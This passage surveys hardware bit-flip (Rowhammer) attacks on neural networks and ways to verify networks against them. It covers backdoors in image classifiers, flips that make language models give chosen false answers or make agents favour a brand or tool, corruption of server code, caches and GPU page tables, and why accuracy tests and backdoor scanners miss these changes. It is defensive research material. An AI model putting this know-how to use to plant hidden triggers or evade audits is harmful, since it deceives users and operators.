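Hammering a page also causes flips the attacker doesn't want, because it flips every cell that is weak under that pattern. Roy and colleagues call these collateral flips. When they repeated Tol and colleagues' attack on an 8-bit VGG-16, a plan for one flip in each of 112 pages produced 3,409 flips on one memory module.

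Their own attack, ROBBIN, starts from the flips that a particular memory module will produce. The attacker can map these first because the pattern stabilizes after about 500 refresh cycles of hammering. ROBBIN then chooses which page of memory should hold each page of the model. It scores each pairing by adding up the estimated effects of the flips that the memory page can produce. For each model page, it simulates the 20 best-scoring memory pages with all their flips, including collateral ones, and keeps the one that raises attack success most while accuracy stays above a set minimum. A 32-bit ResNet-20 fills 265 pages, so this takes at most 5,300 trials instead of millions.

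Roy and colleagues physically tested ROBBIN on three DDR4 modules, from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. The share of pages with at least one weak cell was 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% respectively. On all three, attack success on CIFAR-10 was close to 90% and accuracy stayed above 83%. They also reran the two earlier attacks on the same modules:

| Network and format | Attack | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
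|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 8-bit | ROBBIN | about 90% | 85.4% on average |
| ResNet-20, 8-bit | Tol and colleagues | 83.1% to 87.0% | 80.4% on average |
| VGG-16, 8-bit | ROBBIN | above 90% | 91.4% on average |
| VGG-16, 8-bit | Tol and colleagues | 62.8% to 63.1% | 91.8% on average |
| VGG-16, 32-bit | ROBBIN | above 90% | above 85% |
| VGG-16, 32-bit | OneFlip | 70.1% to 85.6% | 52.5% to 75.2% |

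OneFlip reduced accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points in its authors' tests, but by 18 to 41 points on VGG-16 in this comparison. In a 32-bit model, a single collateral flip in a high exponent bit can cause a loss that large. The comparison may still understate how well OneFlip works, because Roy and colleagues gave every attack a trigger of the same size in the same place, whereas OneFlip depends on shaping the trigger to suit one neuron.

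Much of ROBBIN's success rate also comes from its trigger, a patch of 10 by 10 pixels that covers about a tenth of the image. On an unaltered ResNet-20, the patch produced the attacker's class 62% of the time in the 8-bit version and 49% in the 32-bit version. On the Micron module, the flips raised these rates to 95% and 90%, gains of 33 and 41 percentage points. In OneFlip's own tests, the flip added more than 85 points.

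*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, November 2026) extended the method to integrated graphics processors, which share the computer's main memory. A program on the CPU hammers the weights, and the GPU then reads the altered values directly. The attack placed every page correctly and reproduced the expected flips in all six test configurations (three image classifiers in two number formats). Attack success averaged 88.9%, but average accuracy fell from about 92% to 86.3%. The worst case was a 32-bit ResNet-50, which dropped from 96.1% to 85.1%.

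BridgeHammer assumes the attacker can briefly pause the victim's program to place the pages and hammer them. Operating systems normally let users pause only their own programs, so this requires more than sharing a machine. The attack also builds its backdoors with ROBBIN's method, and some of its results match ROBBIN's to the decimal. It is therefore better evidence that flips can reach an integrated GPU than that the backdoors are reliable.

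The physical demonstrations so far used consumer desktops, where ECC is uncommon, and image classifiers, mostly with CIFAR-10. ROBBIN and BridgeHammer come from the same group and used the same model of processor. None of these backdoor attacks targeted a graphics card with its own memory, the kind of hardware that runs most large models.

The move to real hardware also reversed the trend towards fewer flips. The fault patterns in BridgeHammer contain between 70 and 1,701 flips per model, because the attacker no longer tries to avoid extra flips. A proof that a network tolerates any ten flips would cover the backdoor Tol and colleagues designed, but not BridgeHammer's fault patterns.

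### Language models that give a chosen wrong answer

A language model has no fixed list of classes, so the attacker instead chooses a question and the false answer it should get. The question itself acts as the trigger. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, adapted their earlier single-flip search to this aim. Their loss looks only at the words that make the answer false:

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(y_j | x),

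where the sum runs over the n target tokens y_j, such as the parts of a wrong name, and p is the probability that the model gives each one in its place. Ignoring the rest of the sentence leaves the model's usual phrasing alone. The search picks flips one at a time. It prefers those that lower this loss without lowering accuracy on unrelated exam questions, and stops after at most 50.

The team tested two questions, one about the first US president and one about the world's highest mountain. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for 8-bit weights and the second is for 16-bit (BF16) weights. The last column gives trivia scores after a different attack that used 50 flips.

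| Model | Flips | Reading comprehension | Arithmetic problems | Trivia | Trivia after the other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 / 14 | 56% / 54% | 65% / 75% | 36% / 37% | 61% / 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 / 3 | 76% / 71% | 81% / 85% | 48% / 52% | 68% / 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 7 / 7 | 62% / 67% | 65% / 68% | 52% / 51% | 71% / 73% |

All three models gave both false answers. The side effects are harder to judge because the comparison leaves out the unaltered models. But trivia scores were 15 to 30 percentage points higher after the other attack, so the unaltered models probably scored at least that well. The flips therefore seem to have damaged factual recall in general, not just the answers to two questions.

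Plausible false answers took fewer flips than unrelated ones. One flip made Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, as the first, whereas the unrelated name "Sakiko" took eight. Harrison's name took fewer because the model already gave it a much higher probability. Making the model answer both questions with unrelated names took 32 flips and reduced its arithmetic score to 60%.

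Most of these flips were in the model's last layer, which turns its internal signals into word probabilities. With that layer protected, the attack on Qwen3-8B still worked, but it needed 17 flips instead of 3 with 8-bit weights and 5 instead of 4 with BF16.

Guo and colleagues also mapped about 5.5 million weak cells in DDR3 memory and described how they would place the weights on those cells, but they reported no success rate for physical attacks. Their DDR3 machine had 8 gigabytes of memory, while a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes in BF16. The table therefore shows what the chosen flips would do, but not how often an attacker could produce them all.

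*Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the weights. The attacker knows only the architecture and studies a public model that shares it. The method looks for the layer that most changes the spread of the internal signals, then for large weights in that layer that receive strong signals. The team tested six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, and reported that the same bit positions worked across different tasks and after fine-tuning.

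However, the targeted version of this attack makes the model give one chosen class for every prompt. It has no trigger and is not designed to preserve normal answers, so a few test questions would expose it. No comparable result yet shows a selective backdoor in a language model whose weights the attacker has never seen.

Guo and colleagues note that other researchers have used bit flips to weaken the safety training that stops language models from producing harmful content.

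### Agents that favour a product or a tool

*Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes *Flip-Agent*, an attack on agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps and call outside tools, such as a shop's search function. The trigger is an ordinary word like "sneakers". The attacker cannot edit what users type, so the word has to occur naturally, and the attacker can optimise only which bits to flip.

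The objective again has one term for producing the chosen output on triggered inputs and one for keeping the output on other inputs unchanged. Two more terms address problems specific to agents. One increases the model's attention to the trigger, which can otherwise have too little effect in a long input. The other keeps the output in the format the next step requires.

The team simulated three attacks with up to 50 flips in 8-bit models. In the first, a word in the user's request makes a shopping agent recommend the attacker's brand. In the second, the word appears in text that the agent receives partway through, such as a list of search results. The third makes the agent call the attacker's preferred tool while its final answer stays the same. The table gives the attack success rates, with a dash where the team did not test a model:

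| Model | Word in the request | Word in an intermediate step | Choice of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.1% | 50.0% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 61.1% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 38.9% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 92.6% | 22.2% | 82.1% |
| AgentLM-7B | 99.2% | 94.4% | – |
| AgentLM-13B | 94.4% | 44.4% | – |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B | – | – | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | – | 67.3% |

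The second attack is weaker because the inputs to intermediate steps are longer. For Llama-3.1-8B, they could be more than seven times as long as the user's request. Every rate in that column is a multiple of one-eighteenth, which suggests that the team tested few triggered inputs. The differences between models may therefore be partly due to chance.

Without the trigger word, the altered shopping agents matched the originals' final output in 90% to 100% of cases in the first attack and 75% to 95% in the second. Image-classifier attacks adapted to the same task did worse, with the Targeted Bit Trojan reaching between 0% and 55.6% in the first attack. These adapted attacks rely on a specially designed trigger, which isn't available here. The paper reports no physical bit flips, so its results depend on an attacker being able to flip any 50 bits precisely.

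### Why accuracy tests miss the change

A test set measures only the first term of the attacker's objective, because its inputs do not contain the trigger. OneFlip's 0.01-percentage-point drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 is one extra mistake in 10,000 test images, so running the full test on the altered model would give almost the same score.

The physical backdoors are easier to detect. An operator who knew that a model should score 96% would notice a score of 85% if they tested the copy in memory. But operators usually test a model before they deploy it, and, as Roy and colleagues point out, reloading the file for a later audit restores the clean weights. Tools that search for backdoors also miss the changes unless they examine the running copy, and even then they can fail. Neural Cleanse, a well-known tool, tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and looks for one that stands out. For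 the one-flip backdoors in quantised networks, the trigger it reconstructed for the attacker's class looked no different from the others.

Bit flips may steer an agent without causing an obvious error. If a shopper asks for sneakers and the agent recommends a particular brand, the answer is still reasonable. If the flips change only which tool the agent calls, the final answer stays the same, and a test that scores only final answers will miss the change. To detect it, the tester would have to compare the agent's intermediate steps with those of an intact copy.

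A formal verifier that examined the running weights could detect a backdoor that a test set misses if the trigger changes each pixel only slightly. Tol and colleagues' objective limits how far the trigger may change each pixel, and a robustness specification often defines its set X with the same kind of limit. If the trigger's limit is no larger than the verifier's, X contains the triggered versions of the images being checked, so a working backdoor violates the specification. A complete verifier would find a counterexample, given enough time. Images with a visible trigger, such as ROBBIN's patch, would still fall outside X.

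## Faults in code, cached state and page tables

A verifier that examined the running weights could still approve a model that gives wrong answers, because a bit flip elsewhere in memory can change the output while every weight stays correct. The flip can be in the program that does the arithmetic, the intermediate results that a language model reuses, or the page tables that the hardware uses to locate data in memory. A flip in a page table can also let the attacker write anywhere in the GPU's memory.

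### Reversing a decision in the code

A program's instructions are stored as bits in memory, just as weights are. Many instructions are conditional branches, which jump to another part of the program if a condition holds. On the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, one form of "jump if less than or equal" begins with the byte 01111110, and the matching "jump if greater" begins with 01111111. Flipping the last bit of that byte therefore turns one instruction into its opposite, and the program takes the wrong path without stopping on an invalid-instruction error.

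*JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier attacks that used Rowhammer on code. FrameFlip changed a branch in OpenBLAS, a matrix library that many programs share, so the attack worked on different models. The other attack, from a study of compiled models at the 2025 NDSS security conference, flipped bits in the machine code that compilers such as TVM and Glow generate for a network. This code follows the network's structure. Both attacks targeted networks running on a CPU. They corrupted the arithmetic and made the outputs wrong, so checks on the outputs could detect them.

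A proof about f_θ applies to a program only if the program computes f_θ. After either attack, the weights still equal θ and their hash still matches, but the program computes a different function. In the notation r(x; θ, E) of Szász and colleagues, the flip changes the environment E but not θ.

### Code that a server compiles while it runs

Language-model servers have to run the model again for every token, so they often compile parts of it at run time and reuse the result. vLLM does this just-in-time (JIT) compilation by default. Control code on the CPU selects a compiled version that fits the current request and submits the work to the GPU, which does the model's arithmetic.

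JITterFlip, published in August 2026, targets those two decisions. If a flip makes the control code skip or misdirect work for the GPU, the model produces gibberish. If a flip makes the control code reject a usable compiled version, the server falls back on a slower but valid method, and the user gets the right answer much later.

Few branches can be used to corrupt a model's output or slow its response. The team narrowed the control code to 36,861 conditional branches, ranked them by how closely they matched each decision, and tested the top 20 for each aim. Five of the 20 chosen for corrupting output did so in at least one of four models. Ten of the 20 chosen for slowing responses at least doubled the response time, and five of those ten affected all four models. Three random samples of 20 branches contained none that worked. The attacker needs to know which version of the public PyTorch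 software the server uses, but nothing about the model.

Wang and colleagues then physically flipped single bits in the main memory of a desktop computer with an RTX 3090 graphics card. The table gives the response times and the perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text (1 is perfect). Each row combines results from two separate attacks.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Response time before | Response time after |
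|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.78 | 2,524 | 0.85 s | 105.9 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24.12 | 120 million | 0.79 s | 76.5 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.92 | 411 million | 0.73 s | 77.9 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.04 | 14,600 | 1.05 s | 107.3 s |

In the slowdown attack, every answer matched the original token for token. The team timed only one fixed request per model, with a 32-token answer, so the roughly hundredfold slowdown may not hold for longer answers. The desktop's memory had no ECC, which would have corrected a single bit flip. ECC on the graphics card would not have helped, because the attack never touched the card's memory.

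LM-Fix, which protects only the weights, did not stop branch flips either. On a smaller model, it detected and repaired all four weight flips that the team injected. With LM-Fix running, however, one flipped branch still made responses 184 times slower, and another raised the perplexity more than 37,000-fold. BitShield, which protects compiled network executables, does not currently cover this control code.

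The slowing attack doesn't violate the kind of specification that verifiers check, because it leaves the outputs unchanged and the specification sets no time limit. To detect it, an operator would have to notice the delay or the unexpected recompilation that causes it.

### One branch in a GPU library

Code in GPU memory is also exposed. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from the Toronto group that developed GPUHammer, altered one branch in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of matrix routines. The attack flipped a bit in a page table, not in the branch itself, to gain unrestricted write access to GPU memory. It then overwrote the branch with an instruction that does nothing.

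The change cut the accuracy of five ImageNet classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the level of random guessing, and altered their running time by less than 7%. The team had chosen the branch using only AlexNet, but the change worked on the other four networks too, presumably because they all rely on the same routine.

To find the branch, the team first made a thousand random attempts over 24 hours, but found none that reduced accuracy across all the models. It then searched systematically. It disabled large parts of the library, kept as candidates the parts whose loss hurt accuracy, and divided those further. This narrowed 5,436 branches to 25 in less than two hours, and the team tested each one.

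Lin and colleagues call the attack stealthy because users cannot normally inspect the code on a GPU. A few labelled images would show that the classifier no longer works, but the cause is hard to find. The weights would still match their hash, and reloading only the weights would leave the faulty library in memory.

### Cached results that many requests share

For each token it reads, a language model computes a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j in every attention layer. To process a new token, the layer computes a query vector q and combines the values:

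output = Σ_j a_j × v_j, with a_j = exp(q·k_j) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i),

leaving out a scaling constant. The shares a_j add up to 1 and determine how much each token contributes. Later tokens don't affect the keys and values of earlier ones, so the server stores these vectors in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again.

Many requests to a service begin with the same text, such as the operator's standing instructions. vLLM computes the keys and values for this text once and stores them in blocks, typically of 16 tokens. Every matching request then reads the same copy, and vLLM doesn't check whether that copy has changed since it was stored.

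In the April 2026 study *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated single bit flips in the value vectors of these shared blocks. They chose values because an error there reaches the output directly. If a flip changes one number in v_j by δ, the matching number in the layer's output changes by a_j × δ. An error in a key instead changes how the shares are divided among the tokens.

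They tested each of the 16 bit positions in the BF16 format 150 times on Qwen3-8B. The table shows five of them.

| Bit that flips | Requests with a changed answer | Trials that collapsed into gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| lowest mantissa bit | 19.8% | 0 of 150 |
| highest mantissa bit | 42.7% | 0 of 150 |
| sign | 45.9% | 0 of 150 |
| second-highest exponent bit | 54.2% | 24 of 150 |
| top exponent bit | 91.9% | 127 of 150 |

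For 13 of the 16 positions, fewer than 1% of trials collapsed. The answers changed but still read normally. In one example, the suggested labels for an atom changed from "Hydrogen" or "Helium" to "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". The study counts any difference in wording as a change, and many of the differences were small, so its percentages of changed answers overstate how often a flip made an answer worse.

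The damage lasted as long as the block stayed in the cache, and a block for a popular opening can stay there indefinitely. The researchers sent 100 further requests after each of 240 flips, and the share of altered answers did not fall over time. Requests with a different opening were unaffected in all 120 trials that tested this. An operator who monitors average quality across the service could therefore miss the problem.

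Yamamoto and Matsuura propose hashing each finished block and checking the hash before every reuse. Their version caught all 120 flips in a test and caused no measurable slowdown. The test ran one request at a time on a machine whose CPU and GPU share memory. With a separate graphics card, each check would have to copy about 2.25 megabytes per block to the CPU. A flip just after a check could also affect one batch of requests before the next check finds it.

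vLLM's maintainers declined the patch because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments. Nobody has yet physically flipped a chosen bit in a shared block. An earlier attack, CacheTrap, came closest by using GPUHammer's method on the short-lived cache of a single request. If an attacker did succeed, neither a hash of the weights nor a proof covering altered weights would help, because the cache holds intermediate results.

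### How one flip gives access to all GPU memory

Each program uses its own virtual memory addresses, which the hardware converts to physical ones by looking them up in a page table. An entry in the table gives the number of a frame, a fixed-size piece of physical memory. A program can reach only the frames listed in its own tables, which keeps one user's program out of another's data. On NVIDIA GPUs, the page tables are in GPU memory, where Rowhammer can flip their bits.

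Suppose a page-table entry maps one of the attacker's pages to frame 5, or 0101 in binary. Flipping the first bit gives 1101, so the page now maps to frame 13. If frame 13 holds another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can edit that table with ordinary writes. They can enter any frame number and then read or change whatever that frame contains. They need no more flips, so the location of weak memory cells no longer limits what they can change.

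Three teams presented attacks of this kind at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. NVIDIA's driver normally keeps page tables away from users' data, so an attacker cannot hammer the rows beside them. All three teams filled the area set aside for page tables, so the driver placed new tables among users' data.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues corrupted an entry in the last level of the page tables on an RTX A6000. A usable flip had to hit one of the 16 bits, out of 128 in an entry, that can redirect the entry to a useful place. The weak cell also had to be in a different two-megabyte region from the rows being hammered. About 9% of the flips they found met both conditions. Once they had chosen a flip, the attack took 63 seconds on average over 100 trials.

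In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked the page directory, whose entries point to page tables. A flip there made the GPU use a fake page table that the attacker had written. They found over 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card. The Toronto group had found flips on four other GPU models.

Hu and colleagues also measured between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte across 16 RTX A6000s, so an operator can't infer a limit on one card's flips from another card's result. They found no flips on the newer Ada-generation cards they tested. More than 80% of the flips they found went from 0 to 1, the direction that does most harm to floating-point weights, whereas more than half of GPUThor's went from 1 to 0.

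An attacker with free access can also read the weights and so doesn't need to know them beforehand. Lin and colleagues used such access to copy a language model's weights from a running server.

### What the IOMMU stops

A GPU page-table entry also contains a field that specifies whether the address is in the GPU's memory or the host computer's main memory. An attacker who can edit entries can change this field to try to access the host's memory. The IOMMU is an obstacle because it limits a device's access to main memory.

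Two of the three attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, can take over the host only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default BIOS setting, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). *GPU Memory Exploits*, the two teams' joint website, confirms this for GeForge. The GPUBreach team's summary in Semiconductor Engineering's *GPU Rowhammer Attacks Beyond Data Corruption* (2026) describes GPUBreach's ability to work with the IOMMU on as its main advantage over the other two.

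GPUBreach succeeded because the IOMMU has to allow the GPU some access to main memory. The GPU and its driver exchange messages through shared buffers in that memory, and the driver runs with the operating system's full privileges. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from these buffers without checking them. They supplied false values to make the driver write outside its own buffer, and used those writes to gain root access. NVIDIA could block this step by making the driver check every value it receives from the GPU.

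| Attack | Card | What the flip corrupts | All GPU memory | Host takeover with the IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | page-table entry | yes | no |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 | page-directory entry | yes | no |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | page-table entry | yes | yes |

For a model's weights, the fourth column matters more than the last, because the IOMMU protects the host's memory but not the GPU's. An attacker blocked from host memory can still overwrite every weight on the card.

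ECC was a better defence at the time, since GDDRHammer and GPUBreach both relied on it being off. Lin and colleagues report that two cloud providers supplied cards with ECC off by default. Three months later, GPUThor gained root through an A6000 with ECC on.

### Free writes and the limit on flips

An attacker can also write to a model's weights freely without flipping bits. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated that privileged components of a system can rewrite the weights after the model is loaded. The demonstration did not use Rowhammer, so it is not evidence of how easily bits flip. Eclypsium also has a commercial interest in the risk. Its *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) promotes a product that looks for tampering in firmware, the software built into hardware components.

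A proof that assumes a small number of bit flips does not cover an attacker who can overwrite the parameters freely. For a network with n 8-bit parameters, a proof that it tolerates one flipped bit has to cover 8n altered versions, but this attacker can produce any of the 2^(8n) possible versions. In one of them, the last layer's weights are all zero and the attacker's chosen class has the largest bias, so the network outputs that class for every input. A specification that requires a different class for even one input therefore cannot hold for all these versions.

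The attacker in this example may have flipped only one bit, and that bit was not in a weight. So even if an operator could show that the memory never has more than one bit flip, more than one weight could still change. To prevent this, the operator would also have to protect the page tables, for example with a driver that always stores them away from any row a user's program can hammer.

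## Proving that a quantised network tolerates bit flips

Because attack searches can miss harmful flips, showing that a network is safe requires a proof that covers every flip within a stated limit. In April 2025, Zhang and colleagues published BFAVerifier, the first tool for such proofs on quantised networks. Given a network, a set of inputs and a limit on the flips, it searches for a proof that no allowed flip breaks the specification, or for a flip that does. A proof for the stored weights also holds for the weights in use, provided that any faults stay within the limit.

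### The property and how hard it is to check

The limit has two parts. The attacker may change at most m parameters, weights or biases, and may flip at most n bits in each. If W is the set of all weight vectors θ′ that such changes can produce, the network has bit-flip tolerance when

f(x; θ′) meets the specification for every x in X and every θ′ in W.

The definition covers many kinds of specification, including fairness and the absence of a backdoor, but the experiments mostly test robustness and safety rules for aircraft.

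A straightforward method would build each altered network and give it to an ordinary verifier. For K parameters of Q bits each, the number of ways to change exactly m of them is

C(K, m) × [C(Q, 1) + C(Q, 2) + … + C(Q, n)]^m,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A single 8-bit weight has 8 altered versions if the attacker may flip one bit, 36 for up to two bits and 162 for up to four.

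Zhang and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a violation exists, meaning an input and a set of bit flips that together make the network's output break the specification. A computer can quickly check a proposed violation by running the altered network, but finding one, or showing that none exists, can take far longer. No known method solves every NP-complete problem in time polynomial in its size, and most researchers believe none exists.

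Ordinary verification of ReLU networks was already NP-complete, so adding flips doesn't move the problem into a harder class. To show that verification with flips is at least as hard, the proof places several copies of a network side by side and requires only that one of them gives a correct output. An attacker who may change m parameters can alter at most m copies, so with m + 1 copies at least one is always unchanged. (The paper prints n + 1, apparently by mistake.) The theorem describes the worst case, and many networks are much easier to check.

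### All 32 flips in a small network

Zhang and colleagues use an example 4-bit network with eight weights and all biases set to zero. In units of 0.1, the weights into the first hidden neuron are −7 and −3, and those into the second hidden neuron are 3 and 7. In units of 1/7, the weights into the first output are −7 and 0, and those into the second output are 6 and −1.

For the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons compute −0.7 − 0.3 = −1 and 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, which ReLU turns into 0 and 1. The outputs are then (0, −0.1429), so the network predicts the first class. Flipping the sign bit of the last weight, as described earlier, changes the outputs to (0, 1) and the prediction to the second class.

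The table lists all 32 single-bit flips of the weights for this input, with the altered values ordered from the sign bit to the lowest bit.

| Weight | Stored value | Values after one flip | Effect on the outputs | Flips that change the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 to hidden 1 | −7 (1001) | 1, −3, −5, −8 | none | none |
| input 2 to hidden 1 | −3 (1101) | 5, −7, −1, −4 | none | none |
| input 1 to hidden 2 | 3 (0011) | −5, 7, 1, 2 | second output between −0.20 and −0.03 | none |
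| input 2 to hidden 2 | 7 (0111) | −1, 3, 5, 6 | second output between −0.13 and −0.03 | none |
| hidden 1 to output 1 | −7 (1001) | 1, −3, −5, −8 | none | none |
| hidden 2 to output 1 | 0 (0000) | −8, 4, 2, 1 | first output between −1.14 and 0.57 | sign bit |
| hidden 1 to output 2 | 6 (0110) | −2, 2, 4, 7 | none | none |
| hidden 2 to output 2 | −1 (1111) | 7, −5, −3, −2 | second output between −0.71 and 1 | sign bit |

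Of the 32 possible flips, 16 have no effect because the first hidden neuron outputs zero before and after them. Another 14 change an output but not the class. The remaining two, both in sign bits of the output layer, change the class. Bit-flip tolerance is therefore false for any set X that contains (1, 1), even though a randomly chosen flip has a 30 in 32 chance of leaving the class unchanged.

The definition also lets the attacker flip bits in the biases, which adds 16 cases here. Three of these flips change the class and one produces a tie. Two of the three that change the class are in value bits, so protecting only the sign bits would not make this network tolerant.

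### How BFAVerifier replaces flips with intervals

A set X usually contains too many inputs to check one by one, so BFAVerifier works with ranges of values. For each parameter in turn, it replaces the parameter's value with an interval containing every value that flips could give it, then analyses the network once with that interval.

The analysis, called SymPoly, extends DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019 for networks with fixed weights. DeepPoly follows the whole set X through the network. For each neuron, it keeps an upper and a lower bound as linear expressions in earlier neurons, and the smallest and largest values, l and u, that these bounds allow. Weighted sums are already linear, so DeepPoly can substitute one expression into the next until only the inputs remain.

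ReLU needs an approximation when its input z can be either negative or positive. DeepPoly then encloses it between two straight lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ is 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. For example, if z lies between −1 and 3, the lower line is z and the upper line is 0.75(z + 1).

SymPoly has to bound w × ReLU(z), where w can be anything from w_l to w_u. Let A and B be the lower and upper lines for ReLU(z). The bounds on the product depend on the sign of the weight:

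| Interval for the weight | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| never negative | w_l × A | w_u × B |
| never positive | w_l × B | w_u × A |
| both signs possible | w_l × B | w_u × B |

In the example, a weight between 0.2 and 0.5 gives a product between 0.2z and 0.375(z + 1). An uncertain bias is simpler to handle because SymPoly adds the ends of the bias's interval to the neuron's bounds and loses no precision.

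After the last layer, SymPoly has a range for each output that contains every value the altered network could produce. If the correct class has the highest output throughout these ranges, the parameter is safe. If not, the result is "unknown", because the ranges may also contain outputs that no real flip could cause.

Large intervals make this more likely. For the 8-bit weight of 85, flipping the sign bit gives −43, and the other seven flips give 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93 or 117. BFAVerifier always separates negative values from the rest, because the bounds are loosest for a weight that can have either sign. It therefore handles −43 separately and covers the other values with an interval from 21 to 117. This interval contains 97 whole numbers, but the weight can take only eight of them, including the original 85.

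If SymPoly can't prove the larger interval safe, BFAVerifier splits it at the midpoint. It would next try 21 to 69 and 81 to 117, which drops the impossible values in between. It repeats this until it has proved every piece safe or can't prove a piece that contains a single value.

The last weight of the 4-bit network shows why splitting helps. One flip can turn −1 into −5, −3, −2 or 7. With a single interval from −5 to 7, the second output could be anywhere between −0.71 and 1, which is too wide a range to tell whether the flips are safe. After the split, SymPoly proves the values from −5 to −1 safe for the input (1, 1), leaving only 7 in doubt.

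BFAVerifier passes the undecided parameters to a second stage, mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). This is a standard method for problems with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The constraints describe the network exactly, along with the set X and the requirement that a wrong class wins. If a weight w can take the altered values w¹ to w^R, the program replaces it with

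w + (w¹ − w)δ₁ + (w² − w)δ₂ + … + (w^R − w)δ_R,

where each δ is 0 or 1. Exactly one δ among all the undecided parameters must equal 1, so the program considers one altered parameter at a time. A commercial solver, Gurobi, then looks for a solution. Any solution gives an input and a flip that break the specification, and if there is none, the network is tolerant.

For ReLU networks, the two stages together are sound and complete, given enough time. For sigmoid and tanh, linear constraints can only approximate the curve, so BFAVerifier uses SymPoly alone and may leave a case undecided.

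The method also extends to convolutional layers without adding cases to check. But the interval for a convolutional weight appears in the calculation many times, which loosens the bounds. Zhang and colleagues tested only fully connected networks.

### Results on digits and collision avoidance

Most of the tests used networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. These had 3 or 5 hidden layers, 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons in total, and 4-bit or 8-bit weights. For each network, the team chose 20 images and allowed each pixel to change by at most 0, 2 or 4 units, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attacker could flip up to 1, 2 or 4 bits in one parameter. Every network was robust around its images before the flips.

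The first experiment compared SymPoly with the straightforward method, which ran DeepPoly separately for every flip. It covered 28 networks trained on digits and a random sample of up to 100 weights and 100 biases per layer. For the 8-bit networks, the straightforward method took about 488 hours of GPU time and SymPoly about 15, a speed-up of roughly 33 times. For the 4-bit networks, whose weights have fewer possible flips, the times were 73 and 14 hours.

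The faster method proved safe nearly every parameter that the slower one did, missing at most 0.01% of the sample, and it proved a few that the slower one did not. For 8-bit networks, the share of parameters proved safe fell from 99.0% with one flip and unchanged images to 95.1% with up to four flips and the largest pixel changes.

These shares describe individual parameters, and one unsafe parameter is enough to make the whole network fail. If 99.9% of the parameters in a network of 52,460 are proved safe, about 50 remain in doubt. Proving that a network tolerates bit flips requires proving every parameter safe, so the second set of experiments examined all of them. Each task, consisting of one network, one set of inputs and one limit on the number of flipped bits, had a time limit of one hour.

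The second set also included ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks have six hidden layers of 50 neurons each and recommend one of five actions, such as a weak left turn. Zhang and colleagues used retrained versions because DeepPoly could prove few of the safety rules for the original networks. They kept the 55 pairs of network and rule for which DeepPoly could prove the rule when no bits were flipped.

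| Networks | Tasks | Proved tolerant | Harmful flip found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 8-bit | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Six small digit networks, 8-bit, one flip, unchanged images | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Digit network, 3 layers of 100 neurons | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digit network, 5 layers of 100 neurons | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |
| 3 layers of 100 neurons, sigmoid | 360 | 347 | – | 13 |
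| 3 layers of 100 neurons, tanh | 360 | 311 | – | 49 |

The paper reports that all 360 tasks for the first 100-neuron network were solved, but it also counts 34 timeouts, which leaves 326 solved.

In the ACAS Xu tests, BFAVerifier found a harmful flip in 81% of tasks and proved tolerance in only 8%. One of the safety rules requires a strong right turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A single flipped bit was enough to make each of the nine networks violate that rule. All nine had satisfied it before the flips, so they would have passed ordinary verification.

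The specification probably explains part of the difference from the digit networks. A collision rule covers a wide range of positions and speeds, while a digit task covers one image and its close neighbours. Of the 14 proofs, 13 were for the rule that covers the least urgent situation, a distant aircraft.

On the digit images, larger networks usually did better. For the two 100-neuron ReLU networks, BFAVerifier proved tolerance in all but one of the 240 tasks with unchanged images, and most of the undecided tasks involved the largest pixel changes. But among the small 8-bit networks, the one with five layers of 30 neurons tolerated any single flip on all 20 images, while the one with five layers of 50 failed on all 20. The trend also doesn't extend to the much larger 8-bit language models that Guo and colleagues broke with single flips.

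Zhang and colleagues also found that 4-bit networks tended to be more tolerant than 8-bit ones, but when Rakin and colleagues attacked ResNet-20, using 4 bits instead of 8 gave no clear benefit.

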